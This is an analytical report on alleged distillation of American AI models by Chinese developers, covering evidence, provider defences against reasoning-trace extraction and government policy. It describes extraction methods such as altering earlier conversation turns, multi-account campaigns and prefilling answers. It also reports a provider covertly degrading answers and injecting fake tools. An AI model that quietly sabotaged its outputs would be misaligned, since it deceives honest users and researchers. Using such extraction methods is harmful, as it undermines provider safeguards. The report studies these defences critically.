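A developer would use most of these answers in post-training, which takes far less text than pretraining because the model is learning to use knowledge it already has. According to Lambert, Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset contained 20 billion tokens, and expanding it tenfold would be reasonable. Even at 2,000 tokens per exchange, the February total exceeds Olmo 3's existing dataset.

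DeepSeek's paper on R1 gives an idea of how much distillation can improve a model. The company trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen-32B with large-scale reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the first scored 47% and the distilled copy 72.6%.

DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could use its full reasoning traces, which American companies hide. The student model was also far smaller than the teacher. A developer training a leading model from Claude's visible answers should expect a smaller gain, but the experiment shows that fewer than a million good examples can greatly improve a model.

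Anthropic said in September that its own research had found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected. It didn't say how large the improvement was or describe the student models. Since Anthropic is also the accuser, the finding would be more credible if the company published the experiment.

In reinforcement learning, the student model has to produce its own attempts, but a teacher model can still help by writing the tasks and grading the answers. Anthropic says some of the accused companies wanted tens of thousands of unique tasks for this purpose. Such help makes the developer's own chips more productive but doesn't replace them.

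Lambert thinks Chinese developers distill American models mainly because they are short of chips. A developer could create training data by running its own models, but one with more money than chips can pay an American company to do that computing instead. He thinks getting access to a banned API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. If he is right, export controls are part of the reason distillation matters more to Chinese developers than to American ones.

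### Do the companies that collect more have better models?

The number of exchanges each company allegedly collected doesn't match the strength of its models very well. In February, Anthropic attributed almost four times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to Moonshot, and almost 90 times as many as to DeepSeek. Lambert expected DeepSeek's exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model and guessed that a small team had collected them without much of the company knowing. Between May and July, Alibaba allegedly collected more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but SCSP chose Moonshot's Kimi K3 rather than an Alibaba model for its latest comparison with frontier American models.

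*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published in July, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. Its size is an obvious alternative to distillation as an explanation for its strength, and distillation doesn't provide the chips needed to train a model that big.

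This comparison is good evidence that more exchanges don't automatically make a better model. But it only weakly supports the claim that distillation has little effect, because it covers just a handful of companies, which started with different models and budgets. A company that chose its questions well could also gain more from 3 million answers than another did from 13 million. The counts also leave out exchanges with other American models and any campaigns that went undetected.

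The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was far behind at exploiting software flaws and treats this as support for the distillation allegations. Presumably, the reasoning is that a model trained on another model's answers learns the skills those answers cover and lags on the rest. But Anthropic argues that gains from distillation spread to other subjects, including hacking, even when the collected exchanges hardly mention them. If that is right, weakness at hacking is not evidence of distillation. Concentrating on popular benchmarks would also produce a model with uneven skills, and Lambert says Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look closer to the frontier than they are.

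*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that other researchers saw no evidence for the distillation claims against Moonshot, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Anthropic and the US agencies have since published more detailed allegations, so the objection about evidence is weaker now. The innovations still matter, because a company can distil a rival's model and also have good ideas of its own.

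### The $5.6 million model

In early 2025, many people took DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million as proof that a Chinese company could match American ones for a tiny fraction of the money. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek counted the hours its Nvidia H800 chips had run and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

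| Stage of training V3 | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Teaching it to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek wrote that this figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries, the price of buying the chips and the extra training later done for R1. It is therefore a plausible price for renting the chips for one run, but a poor guide to what it cost to build a company that could carry out that run.

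The NSA, CISA and FBI also object that DeepSeek's figure omits the cost of the data it allegedly acquired through distillation, but they didn't estimate that cost. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies used DeepSeek's own number to criticize the company without providing an independent accounting.

A rough calculation suggests that buying the answers would not have changed the total much. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, its most expensive widely available reasoning model, including tokens for the model's hidden reasoning. At that price, a billion tokens would have cost $60,000. Ten billion would have cost $600,000, or about 11% of DeepSeek's figure. Resellers often charge less.

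The agencies may instead mean what DeepSeek would have had to spend to create equally good data without using an American model. That could be far more, especially if it had to pay experts to write solutions. But DeepSeek saved that money, so it wouldn't belong in an account of what the company spent. It is relevant to whether a developer without access to American models could achieve the same result.

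The agencies list twelve models whose outputs DeepSeek allegedly used for training. The list is little help in judging how much of DeepSeek's progress came from copying, because at least eight of the models came out after R1 and can't have contributed to the $5.6 million training run.

In this breakdown, pretraining accounted for about 96% of the cost, and DeepSeek kept that cost down mainly through engineering. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which takes less computing. Training on ChatGPT's answers can't explain either choice, but it could have had a large effect on the $10,000 post-training stage, which did a lot to determine how V3 behaved.

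### Distillation in the open

The Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents is the best evidence that distillation is routine in China. The documents show that distillation has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that specialists prepare training material for smaller models.

The Reuters review shows that distillation is widespread, but it mostly describes using distillation to make small, cheap models good at selected tasks. It therefore doesn't show that distillation made Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's models strong.

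The number of documents can overstate or understate how much China depends on distillation. Reuters doesn't compare the 300 documents with Chinese AI research that doesn't involve American models, so their number doesn't show how large that dependence is. Published work also leaves out what companies prefer to hide. Jamestown, which reviewed distillation for military use, points out that the studies it found used American models from 2023 and 2024, so they show only the minimum that Chinese developers can do now. It adds that admitting to distillation would undermine China's claims of technological self-reliance.

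The Shanghai team that trained a Qwen model on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle innovation and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by the companies they copy.

### The delays of late 2026

A better test would be to see how much progress Chinese companies make without distillation. Something like this test began in the autumn of 2026, as American companies made their models harder to distil. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but fell behind. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.AI then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year.

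A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had also slowed that company's work. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays the same person's explanation that Google's and Meta's latest models were attractive substitutes for those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company wouldn't look for other models to distill if distillation were useless to it.

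On 19 November, however, a US rule took effect that limits Chinese companies' access to American chips in data centres abroad. Z.AI's launch could now slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot loses overseas computing entirely, it expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4's release around the middle of 2027.

At face value, these estimates suggest that chips matter more, but they cover restrictions of different severity. The reported delay at Z.AI before the rule was about a month, and the safeguards caused only part of it. Those safeguards have made distillation harder without ending it. Moonshot expects to lose at least six months without overseas chips, but that estimate assumes it loses all its overseas computing, which hadn't happened when Reuters published the forecast.

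Several things make the effects hard to separate:

- **The two measures overlap.** The rule arrived while Z.AI was already late and Moonshot was changing teachers, so any delay from then on could come from either.
- **Each measure makes the other worse.** A developer that can't get answers from Claude needs more chips to generate its own training data, and one that loses chips has more reason to seek answers from Claude.
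- **The new model is much bigger.** GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters. GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released on 23 November, builds on a model with 750 billion. A fourfold increase in size could cause a delay by itself.
- **The sources are insiders.** Blaming American restrictions is more comfortable than admitting that a training run went badly.

Moonshot rents chips abroad to train its models, and Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to Kimi K3. Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. The rule should therefore hurt Z.AI less than Moonshot, while both companies face the same safeguards. This difference makes them useful to compare, and the table lists what could be learned from their next models.

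| What happens next | Likelier cause |
|---|---|
| Moonshot finds enough chips in Europe or China, but Kimi K4 is still late or weak | Safeguards |
| Moonshot keeps distilling successfully but loses its chips, and Kimi K4 is late | Chip rule |
| New Chinese models fall behind mainly in the skills their developers used to distil | Safeguards |
| New Chinese models are smaller, less frequent and weaker at almost everything | Chip rule |
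| Z.AI recovers while Moonshot falls further behind | Chip rule |

None of these outcomes would be conclusive. For example, Z.AI's Chinese chips could be slow or unreliable, and Moonshot could replace Claude's answers with Gemini's well enough that the safeguards seem to have had no effect. Results from Chinese companies that neither distilled American models nor rented chips abroad would help, because they would show how fast a developer advances without doing either.

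The cleanest evidence would come from training the same base model twice, once with answers from American models and once without, using the same amount of computing each time. Chinese developers have the data to do this for their own models but little reason to publish the result. Anthropic could run a version of this test by training an open Chinese model with and without Claude's answers. If it published the scores from both runs, outsiders could at least see how much Claude's answers help a capable rival.

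## How do AI companies block copying through their own services?

A provider can't take back answers that a developer has already collected, so it has to prevent the collection. OpenAI and Anthropic check who opens an account, look for accounts that act together, screen requests, hide their models' full reasoning and close the accounts they catch. Both companies report that outsiders can now extract much less of the hidden reasoning. These are the companies' own measurements, and they give little evidence about the copying of ordinary visible answers, which a developer can also train on.

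### Who may open an account

AI companies first check customers at sign-up. Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. The rule covers, for example, a Chinese company's office in Singapore, which a check of the customer's location would miss. To apply it, Anthropic has to find out who owns the customer, which a payment card and an email address rarely reveal.

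AI News reports that Anthropic also tightened verification for education accounts, security-research programmes and start-ups. These checks are voluntary, but governments have proposed requiring some of them.

OpenAI changed its usage policies on 20 November 2026. Businesses that resell direct access to its models now need approval in advance, but companies that only build a model into a feature of their own app do not, according to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The new policies also forbid customers to use OpenAI's models to write training data, grade answers or filter data for a model meant to replace OpenAI's. This applies even to someone, such as a data contractor, who does the work for another company and trains no model.

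### Finding accounts that act together

A limit on each account does little against a campaign that uses thousands of accounts. In the campaign that OpenAI linked to people associated with Moonshot, more than 4,000 users sent about 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July. That is about four each, too few for any reasonable limit to stop. OpenAI didn't say how many of these attempts succeeded.

OpenAI looks for features that requests and accounts share, much as investigators did when they attributed the campaigns, and acts against the whole group at once. Anthropic uses classifiers on its traffic and "behavioural fingerprinting", which means recognising an operation by how it uses the service. Both companies also pass clues to other AI companies.

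Most of the later defences protect only hidden reasoning. Finding linked accounts can also protect ordinary answers, because a provider that recognises a copying campaign can cut it off altogether.

### Screening each request

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, in this case likely attempts to extract reasoning and everything else. OpenAI screens each request in three ways:

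1. It trains the main model to recognise and refuse requests for its hidden reasoning. The training examples include attacks that worked in the past, along with ordinary requests for an explanation, which the model should still answer.
2. One classifier examines what the customer sends.
3. Another examines what the model produces. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, notes that it also covers the instructions a model sends to outside tools, such as a search engine, because reasoning could leak through those too.

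Anthropic installed a two-stage classifier in October and says it is about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to make biological weapons (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*).

Honest customers, such as students and auditors, may ask a model to show how it reached an answer, and so may distillers. This makes it hard for the classifier to tell a request for an explanation written for the reader from an attempt to get the model's private reasoning.

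### What hiding the reasoning withholds

OpenAI and Anthropic show customers at most a summary of a model's reasoning trace. Google showed Gemini's traces but soon hid them, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects.

To test how much this protects, Anthropic trained one student model on full traces and another on summaries. It reported the results in its October 2026 post, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*. The student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The gap measures how much a distiller loses by getting only summaries, but not how much the second student learned from them.

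OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes a similar experiment on computer security. The teacher, a model of the GPT-6 Astra class, carried out programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model, one on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and one on the full text, then gave both a little reinforcement learning. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as web browsers. The table gives the scores that 日本時事新聞 reports.

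| Test | Stage | Reasoning allowed | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 tokens | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | about 520,000 tokens | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | about 520,000 tokens | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | about 520,000 tokens | 30.6% | 38.4% |

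The student trained on full traces did better in every comparison when it had plenty of room to reason. It did worse on ExploitBench when it had little room, perhaps because it had learned to reason at length and ran out of space. Full traces are therefore most valuable to a developer with enough computing power to let its model reason for a long time, which a company short of chips may not have.

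On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning removed much of the advantage of training on full traces. The student trained on them scored almost nine times as high as the other student before reinforcement learning and 1.25 times as high afterwards. This fits the argument of *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a defence can look effective right after distillation and then weaken with further training. But on ExploitBench the gap between the students grew from 6.4 to 9.8 points, so OpenAI's results don't settle whether further training weakens the defence.

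Distillers can also learn something from summaries. In experiments for *The Distillation Game* (2026), even student models that did not try to get around the defence recovered a meaningful amount of ability. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* argues that if a summary contains the same information as the trace, it should be possible to reconstruct an approximate trace from it. However, a short summary leaves a lot out, and the 8.6-point gap in Anthropic's experiment suggests that the missing part is useful.

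### Tying reasoning to its conversation

Because a model working on a long task needs its earlier reasoning, the customer's program sends back an encrypted copy of it. The customer can't read the copy but the model can, so providers have to prevent anyone from using the model to reveal the reasoning.

Anthropic's answer is a check called preserved thinking. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page, it works roughly like this:

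1. The customer's program sends a new message with the whole conversation so far, including the encrypted block of Claude's earlier reasoning.
2. The API checks whether everything that came before the block is the same as when Claude produced it. That includes earlier messages, the developer's standing instructions and the list of tools Claude may use.
3. If it all matches, Claude can read the block. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, or removes the block and lets Claude answer without it if the developer has chosen that option.

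Anthropic says distillers often alter earlier parts of a conversation to get at the model's reasoning. The check makes such a block useless to them.

The API also ties blocks to particular models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* developer documentation explains that Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, can't read blocks from Claude Fable 5.1. This stops a distiller from taking a strong model's reasoning to a weaker model with weaker safeguards. On several recent models, a block can be used only by the account that produced it or a linked account. The account rule also protects honest customers if a transcript leaks, since its encrypted reasoning may contain private information.

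OpenAI has similar checks. GPT-6.2 discards its earlier reasoning if someone rewrites the messages that came before that reasoning, and older models with weaker protection can't read the reasoning of newer ones.

Anthropic first applied preserved thinking to API accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the most distillation among new accounts. Preserved thinking applies to everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

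### Closing accounts

A ban stops a distiller from collecting more answers through the banned account, but the distiller keeps the answers it already has. 杨 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts over distillation. OpenAI's weekly account closures rose sharply in the summer of 2026.

The number of bans is a poor measure of success because it rises when a provider gets better at detection, when distillers open more accounts, and when the provider bans more innocent customers. Anthropic's checks make a ban somewhat more effective, because a new account can't use the encrypted reasoning that the banned one gathered.

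### What the reported falls measure

Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by "around 90 to 99 percent". This figure covers only reasoning tokens, which Anthropic counted on its own platform. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens is "10 to 100 times lower".

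A 90% fall would leave distillers with ten times as much data as a 99% fall. If they had been extracting 10 billion reasoning tokens a month, a 90% fall would leave them with a billion a month, or 200,000 traces of 5,000 tokens each. That could still be quite useful, since DeepSeek greatly improved a Qwen model with four times that many examples. A 99% fall would leave them with only 20,000 traces a month.

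Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises. If distillers switch to a method that its classifiers miss, the measured amount will fall, but the real amount may not. The company describes the evidence as early, but there is some outside support for it. People familiar with Z.AI and Moonshot told Reuters that better safeguards had slowed both companies' work.

OpenAI measured something else, the share of test attacks that succeed. Six AI models played the attacker, using only the information an outside customer would have and changing tactics as they went. Their average success rates were:

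| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The model and the safeguards both changed between the columns, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. The test also used programs in a laboratory as the attackers, whereas a company with a large budget can employ people to look for weaknesses for months.

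Even with a low success rate, some attacks will probably work if there are enough attempts. OpenAI saw 16,000 requests on those two days in July. If that many attacks each had a 0.2% chance of working, about 32 would succeed, compared with 8,640 at 54%. That is a large improvement, provided that attackers don't find a method that the six models missed.

### Why most blocks could still be mistakes

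Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. OpenAI's November document contains no comparable figure. Even with an error rate of 0.1%, most blocked requests can be legitimate if distillation is rare, and the same problem arises when screening employees for spies.

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, and 1 in 10,000 is part of a distillation campaign. Its classifier catches 90% of the distillation requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others.

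| | Distillation | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Blocked | 900 | about 10,000 |
| Let through | 100 | about 9,989,000 |

In this invented example, only about 8% of the blocked requests came from distillers. If 1 request in 100 were illicit instead, the same classifier would block 90,000 requests correctly and about 9,900 wrongly, so about 90% of its blocks would be right. Neither company has published the real share of illicit requests, but the calculation suggests a good reason to start with new accounts, where Anthropic says abuse is most concentrated.

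Small error rates matter more to developers of agents than to people who chat with a model. If an agent makes 200 requests during a task and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a wrongful block, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

In practice the errors won't be independent. Most developers may never see one, while someone whose ordinary work resembles distillation, such as building a test for language models, may see them constantly. Anthropic also charges for the requests it blocks and acknowledges that this is a drawback.

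A provider needs much better evidence to close an account than to refuse a request, because a wrongful ban can shut down a business, while a wrongly refused request is an inconvenience if the customer can rephrase it.

### Changing the answers instead

A provider can also answer a request in a way that teaches a student less. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced one such method. Before the teacher chooses each token, the provider's program uses a small stand-in student to estimate how much training on each possible token would harm a student. It then makes the more harmful tokens likelier, choosing token v with a probability proportional to

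p(v) · exp(λ · Δ(v)),

where p(v) is the teacher's usual probability for the token, Δ(v) is the estimated harm and λ sets the strength of the effect. (This is the formula at the usual sampling temperature.) Suppose the teacher would choose between two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The second word's probability rises to about 0.52. Either word may be acceptable to a reader, but thousands of such choices make the text poor training material.

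These defenses also make the model being copied (the "teacher") somewhat worse, not only the model trained on its answers (the "student"). In tests on school mathematics problems, one method reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, a paper from ETH Zurich, repeated the test with more capable opponents. The original evaluation assumed a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues argue that anyone evaluating a defence should state three things about the assumed distiller:

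- the query budget Q, meaning how many requests it can send
- the data budget D, meaning how many different questions it has
- the interface profile P, meaning what the API lets a customer control and see

In tests with a fixed set of 5,231 questions, cleaning up the collected answers recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. When the number of requests was at least twice the number of questions, the student almost matched one trained on unaltered answers at the defence's three mildest settings. When customers could also supply the opening of the model's answer, the student came close at all five settings tested, given enough requests. Anthropic removed that feature from Claude with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The defence reduced the student's accuracy by 40% or by only a few percent, depending on the assumptions.

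Their argument for allowing extra requests is good. If altered answers are wrong more often, honest customers have to ask again until they get a correct one, and a distiller can do the same. A provider therefore can't assume that distillers will give up sooner than its customers.

The experiments used a teacher with 7 billion weights and a student with 3 billion, so they don't show how well OpenAI's or Anthropic's defences work. They show what an outsider would need to know to judge OpenAI's 0.2%, including how many attempts each attacker got. Libon and colleagues also warn that a defence can be worse than none if its provider overstates its strength, because people stop looking for a better one. This seems most likely if a company or government treats altered answers as a substitute for detection.

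### Should a provider do it secretly?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that users couldn't see. According to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026), the safeguards made the model less capable for people developing leading language models, for instance when they worked on training pipelines or chip designs. Clubic's *Anthropic s'excuse* (2026) calls them a hidden filter that degraded answers meant for distillation. The first description is much broader, because it would include a university researcher who had no intention of training on Claude's answers.

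The research firm SemiAnalysis and others called the policy "secret sabotage". Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reported that Anthropic apologised and reversed it two days after the release. The company also promised to be more open about its restrictions.

Libon and colleagues cite another covert measure, revealed when the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked. The API silently added descriptions of fake tools to some sessions. A model trained on records of those sessions would learn about tools that don't exist.

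Three months after Anthropic's apology, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advised American companies to alter their outputs covertly to defend against distillation. The argument for secrecy is that a distiller can learn from a visible refusal which requests the provider can recognise, then adjust them and try again. A distiller who gets subtly worse answers may keep paying for them and train a model on them before noticing, whereas one who is banned may only open another account.

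The false-positive calculation is a strong argument against degrading answers instead of blocking them. With the invented inputs above, a provider that did this would secretly give bad answers to about 10,000 honest requests to spoil 900 others. A customer who sees an error can complain or use another service, but one who gets plausible, deliberately flawed code may install it. Some of the 900 requests may also come from innocent people, since Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude.

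Secrecy also makes models harder to evaluate. A researcher who gets poor results can't tell whether the cause is a weak model or a provider that mistook the research for distillation.

Distillers can also discard many bad answers, especially in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the result. Secretly degrading answers would so work least well in the subjects that the accused companies allegedly wanted most. Subtler changes that leave the final answer correct would be harder to filter out, but Libon and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that they would work for long.

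A provider might reasonably degrade answers in secret when it has overwhelming evidence against a group of accounts and wants to study them before closing them. Doing this routinely whenever a classifier flags possible copying would harm too many honest customers. A defence can also be open, as with preserved thinking, where Anthropic documents the rule and each response lists any reasoning the API has removed.

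### What the defences cost honest customers

Many developers edit earlier parts of a conversation for ordinary reasons. They shorten old messages to save money, add reminders or change the tools available to an agent. Under the new checks, these edits can cause an error or remove the model's earlier reasoning. Claude or GPT-6.2 then has to redo that reasoning, which takes more time and tokens and can make the answer worse.

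OpenAI and Anthropic both advise developers to add to a conversation without rewriting it, and both offer their own tools for shortening one. Leaving earlier text unchanged lowers costs because the API can reuse more of what it has already processed. However, it is less convenient when a developer needs to remove something. For example, a developer who deletes a password from the history of a Claude conversation must also delete all the reasoning that came after the password first appeared.

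Hiding reasoning traces also hinders outside research. Interconnects notes that prominent early work on reasoning models relied on Gemini's traces before Google hid them. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, calls distillation from closed models a long-standing grey area and says the open Olmo models learned from a mixture of open and closed models. Rules strict enough to stop Moonshot could also stop academics who publish their data and methods.

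The loss may be more serious for people who supervise agents. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the first sign that an agent is going wrong often appears in its reasoning. A customer who can see that an agent is planning to delete a database has a chance to stop it before it acts. OpenAI makes much the same point about its own safety work, in which monitoring programs check reasoning traces for unsafe behaviour.

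OpenAI and Anthropic can still do this kind of monitoring when they hide traces from customers, because they can read the full traces on their own servers. But customers must then depend on a company that may not know what a particular agent is supposed to be doing. A summary helps, but it may omit the one sentence that would have worried the customer. Traces are also an incomplete record of why a model acts as it does, as O'Shei acknowledges, so customers need logs and limits on what an agent can do whether or not they can see the traces.

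A provider could give full traces to independent auditors and to customers with a good reason to see them, under contracts that forbid training models on the traces. It would first have to verify who those customers were, and the traces could leak from any recipient.

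## What have governments done and proposed?

As of 5 December 2026, the US government has restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips, barred DeepSeek from some government work and promised to help AI companies share information. It isn't publicly known to have sanctioned any company for distilling an American model. Two bills, the House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* and the Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), would punish unauthorised distillation directly, but neither has become law.

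| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | What it reaches | Proof it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Proposed in January 2024, not in force | Foreign customers who rent computers | None of copying |
| Export licences for model weights | Issued in January 2025, withdrawn that May | Transfers of weights abroad | The model's size and the destination |
| Ban on DeepSeek in defence and intelligence work | Law since December 2025 | Government use of the model | None, because the law names the company |
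| White House memo | Policy since 23 April 2026 | Distillation | None, because it sets no penalty |
| House bill | Approved in committee on 22 April 2026 | Distillation and proxy resellers | A government assessment |
| Senate bill | Introduced in August 2026 | Distillation and proxy resellers | A government assessment |
| Limits on chips in overseas data centres | In force since 19 November 2026 | Computing power for training | Where a customer or its owner is based |
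| Entity List | In force, but no known listing for distillation | Exports to the listed company | "Reasonable cause to believe" |

### Know-your-customer rules

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies that rent out computers. Such rules require a provider to establish who a customer is before or while serving them, as banks must. The cloud companies would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and network addresses. If the customer was itself a company, they would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it.

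The proposal would also have required cloud companies to tell the government within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind this reporting requirement. An older order that called for the identity checks remained in effect, but no final rule is publicly known to have followed.

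The proposal would have missed distillers while they collected answers, because someone who sends prompts to Claude doesn't rent a computer to run their own software. It might have caught a developer that later trained the student model on a rented American machine, which would have given investigators the evidence of training that AI companies usually lack. But a developer could have avoided the rule by using its own chips or a foreign cloud.

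The government could extend the checks to model APIs. AI companies would then collect the same details and might have to report customers they suspect of unauthorised distillation, much as banks report suspected money laundering. Deciding whom to check would be difficult. A rule that covered only heavy users would miss the accounts in Anthropic's June complaint about Alibaba, because they averaged about 26 requests a day. A student using a coding agent could exceed that in an hour, so a threshold low enough to catch those accounts would cover almost every paying customer.

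Resellers weaken the check because a provider that verifies a reseller doesn't learn who the reseller's customers are. The 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to make their foreign resellers carry out the same checks. That could work for authorised resellers, but not for proxy resellers, which sign up as ordinary customers.

A developer can also create a shell company. For example, it could set up a firm in Singapore with a local director and five shareholders who each own 20%, so nobody reaches the 25% threshold. The provider is still supposed to find out who really controls the firm, but it has to rely largely on what the firm tells it.

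Identity checks would take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy. A hobbyist might have to upload a passport to try out an idea, and a start-up might wait days for approval. Every provider would also hold identity documents that hackers would like to steal. But even an imperfect check would force a distiller that now needs thousands of fake accounts to find thousands of convincing identities. A provider that knows its customer's real name can also sue more easily. The government could reduce these problems by limiting the checks to resellers and to buyers of the most capable models, and by letting providers record that they checked a document instead of keeping a copy.

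Neither bill in Congress would require AI companies to check their customers' identities. But sanctions could have much the same effect, because a company barred from dealing with DeepSeek would have to check whether DeepSeek was among its customers.

### The White House memo and information sharing

The White House memo of 23 April made four commitments, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The administration would tell American AI companies which foreign actors were distilling their models and how, help the companies coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold those actors accountable. The memo imposes no duties on companies and doesn't specify which measures the government might use. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the Washington think tank IAPS, urged the White House to name the legal powers it planned to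 rely on.

The joint advisory in September partly fulfilled the first commitment by naming six companies and describing their alleged methods. Such sharing is useful against distillers that use several providers, because each provider can look for accounts and payment patterns that another has already identified. It is fast because it requires no proof beyond the first company's suspicion, but if Anthropic misidentifies a customer and OpenAI and Google act on its warning, an innocent business could lose access to all three.

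Antitrust law also limits what the companies can share. Competitors that agree to refuse the same customers may be organising an illegal boycott. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that uncertainty about the law was limiting how much information companies shared about distillation. Just Security expects courts to allow companies to share narrow technical clues, after weighing the benefits against any harm to competition. But company lawyers have to make that judgement case by case, and they tend to be cautious.

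In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law shouldn't be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", and Congress wrote a similar protection into law the following year. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, August 2026) supported a bill that would do the same for AI security. The next month, Gold reported that senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

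A broad exemption would be risky because the largest AI companies could use it to discuss prices or keep out smaller rivals. Congress could avoid most of this risk by protecting only the exchange of account details and technical signs of copying, and by letting customers challenge warnings about themselves.

In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described a more modest bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation. Guidance can't stop a company that is determined to distill a model, but it avoids the risk of punishing an innocent one. It would probably help smaller providers most, since they lack investigators like those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

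### Export controls on weights

In January 2025, during the last week of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department published the AI diffusion rule. Most of it was about chips, but it also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

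The control covered weights that a company sent abroad, for example to run its model in a foreign data centre. It didn't cover distillation. A thief won't apply for a licence, but the government can use licences to make companies protect their weights before storing them abroad. Prosecutors would also gain another charge to bring against thieves. Deliberately exporting a controlled item without a licence carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for theft of trade secrets, and prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the thief meant to help a foreign government, which is the point on which Ding's espionage convictions failed.

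### Chips in overseas data centres

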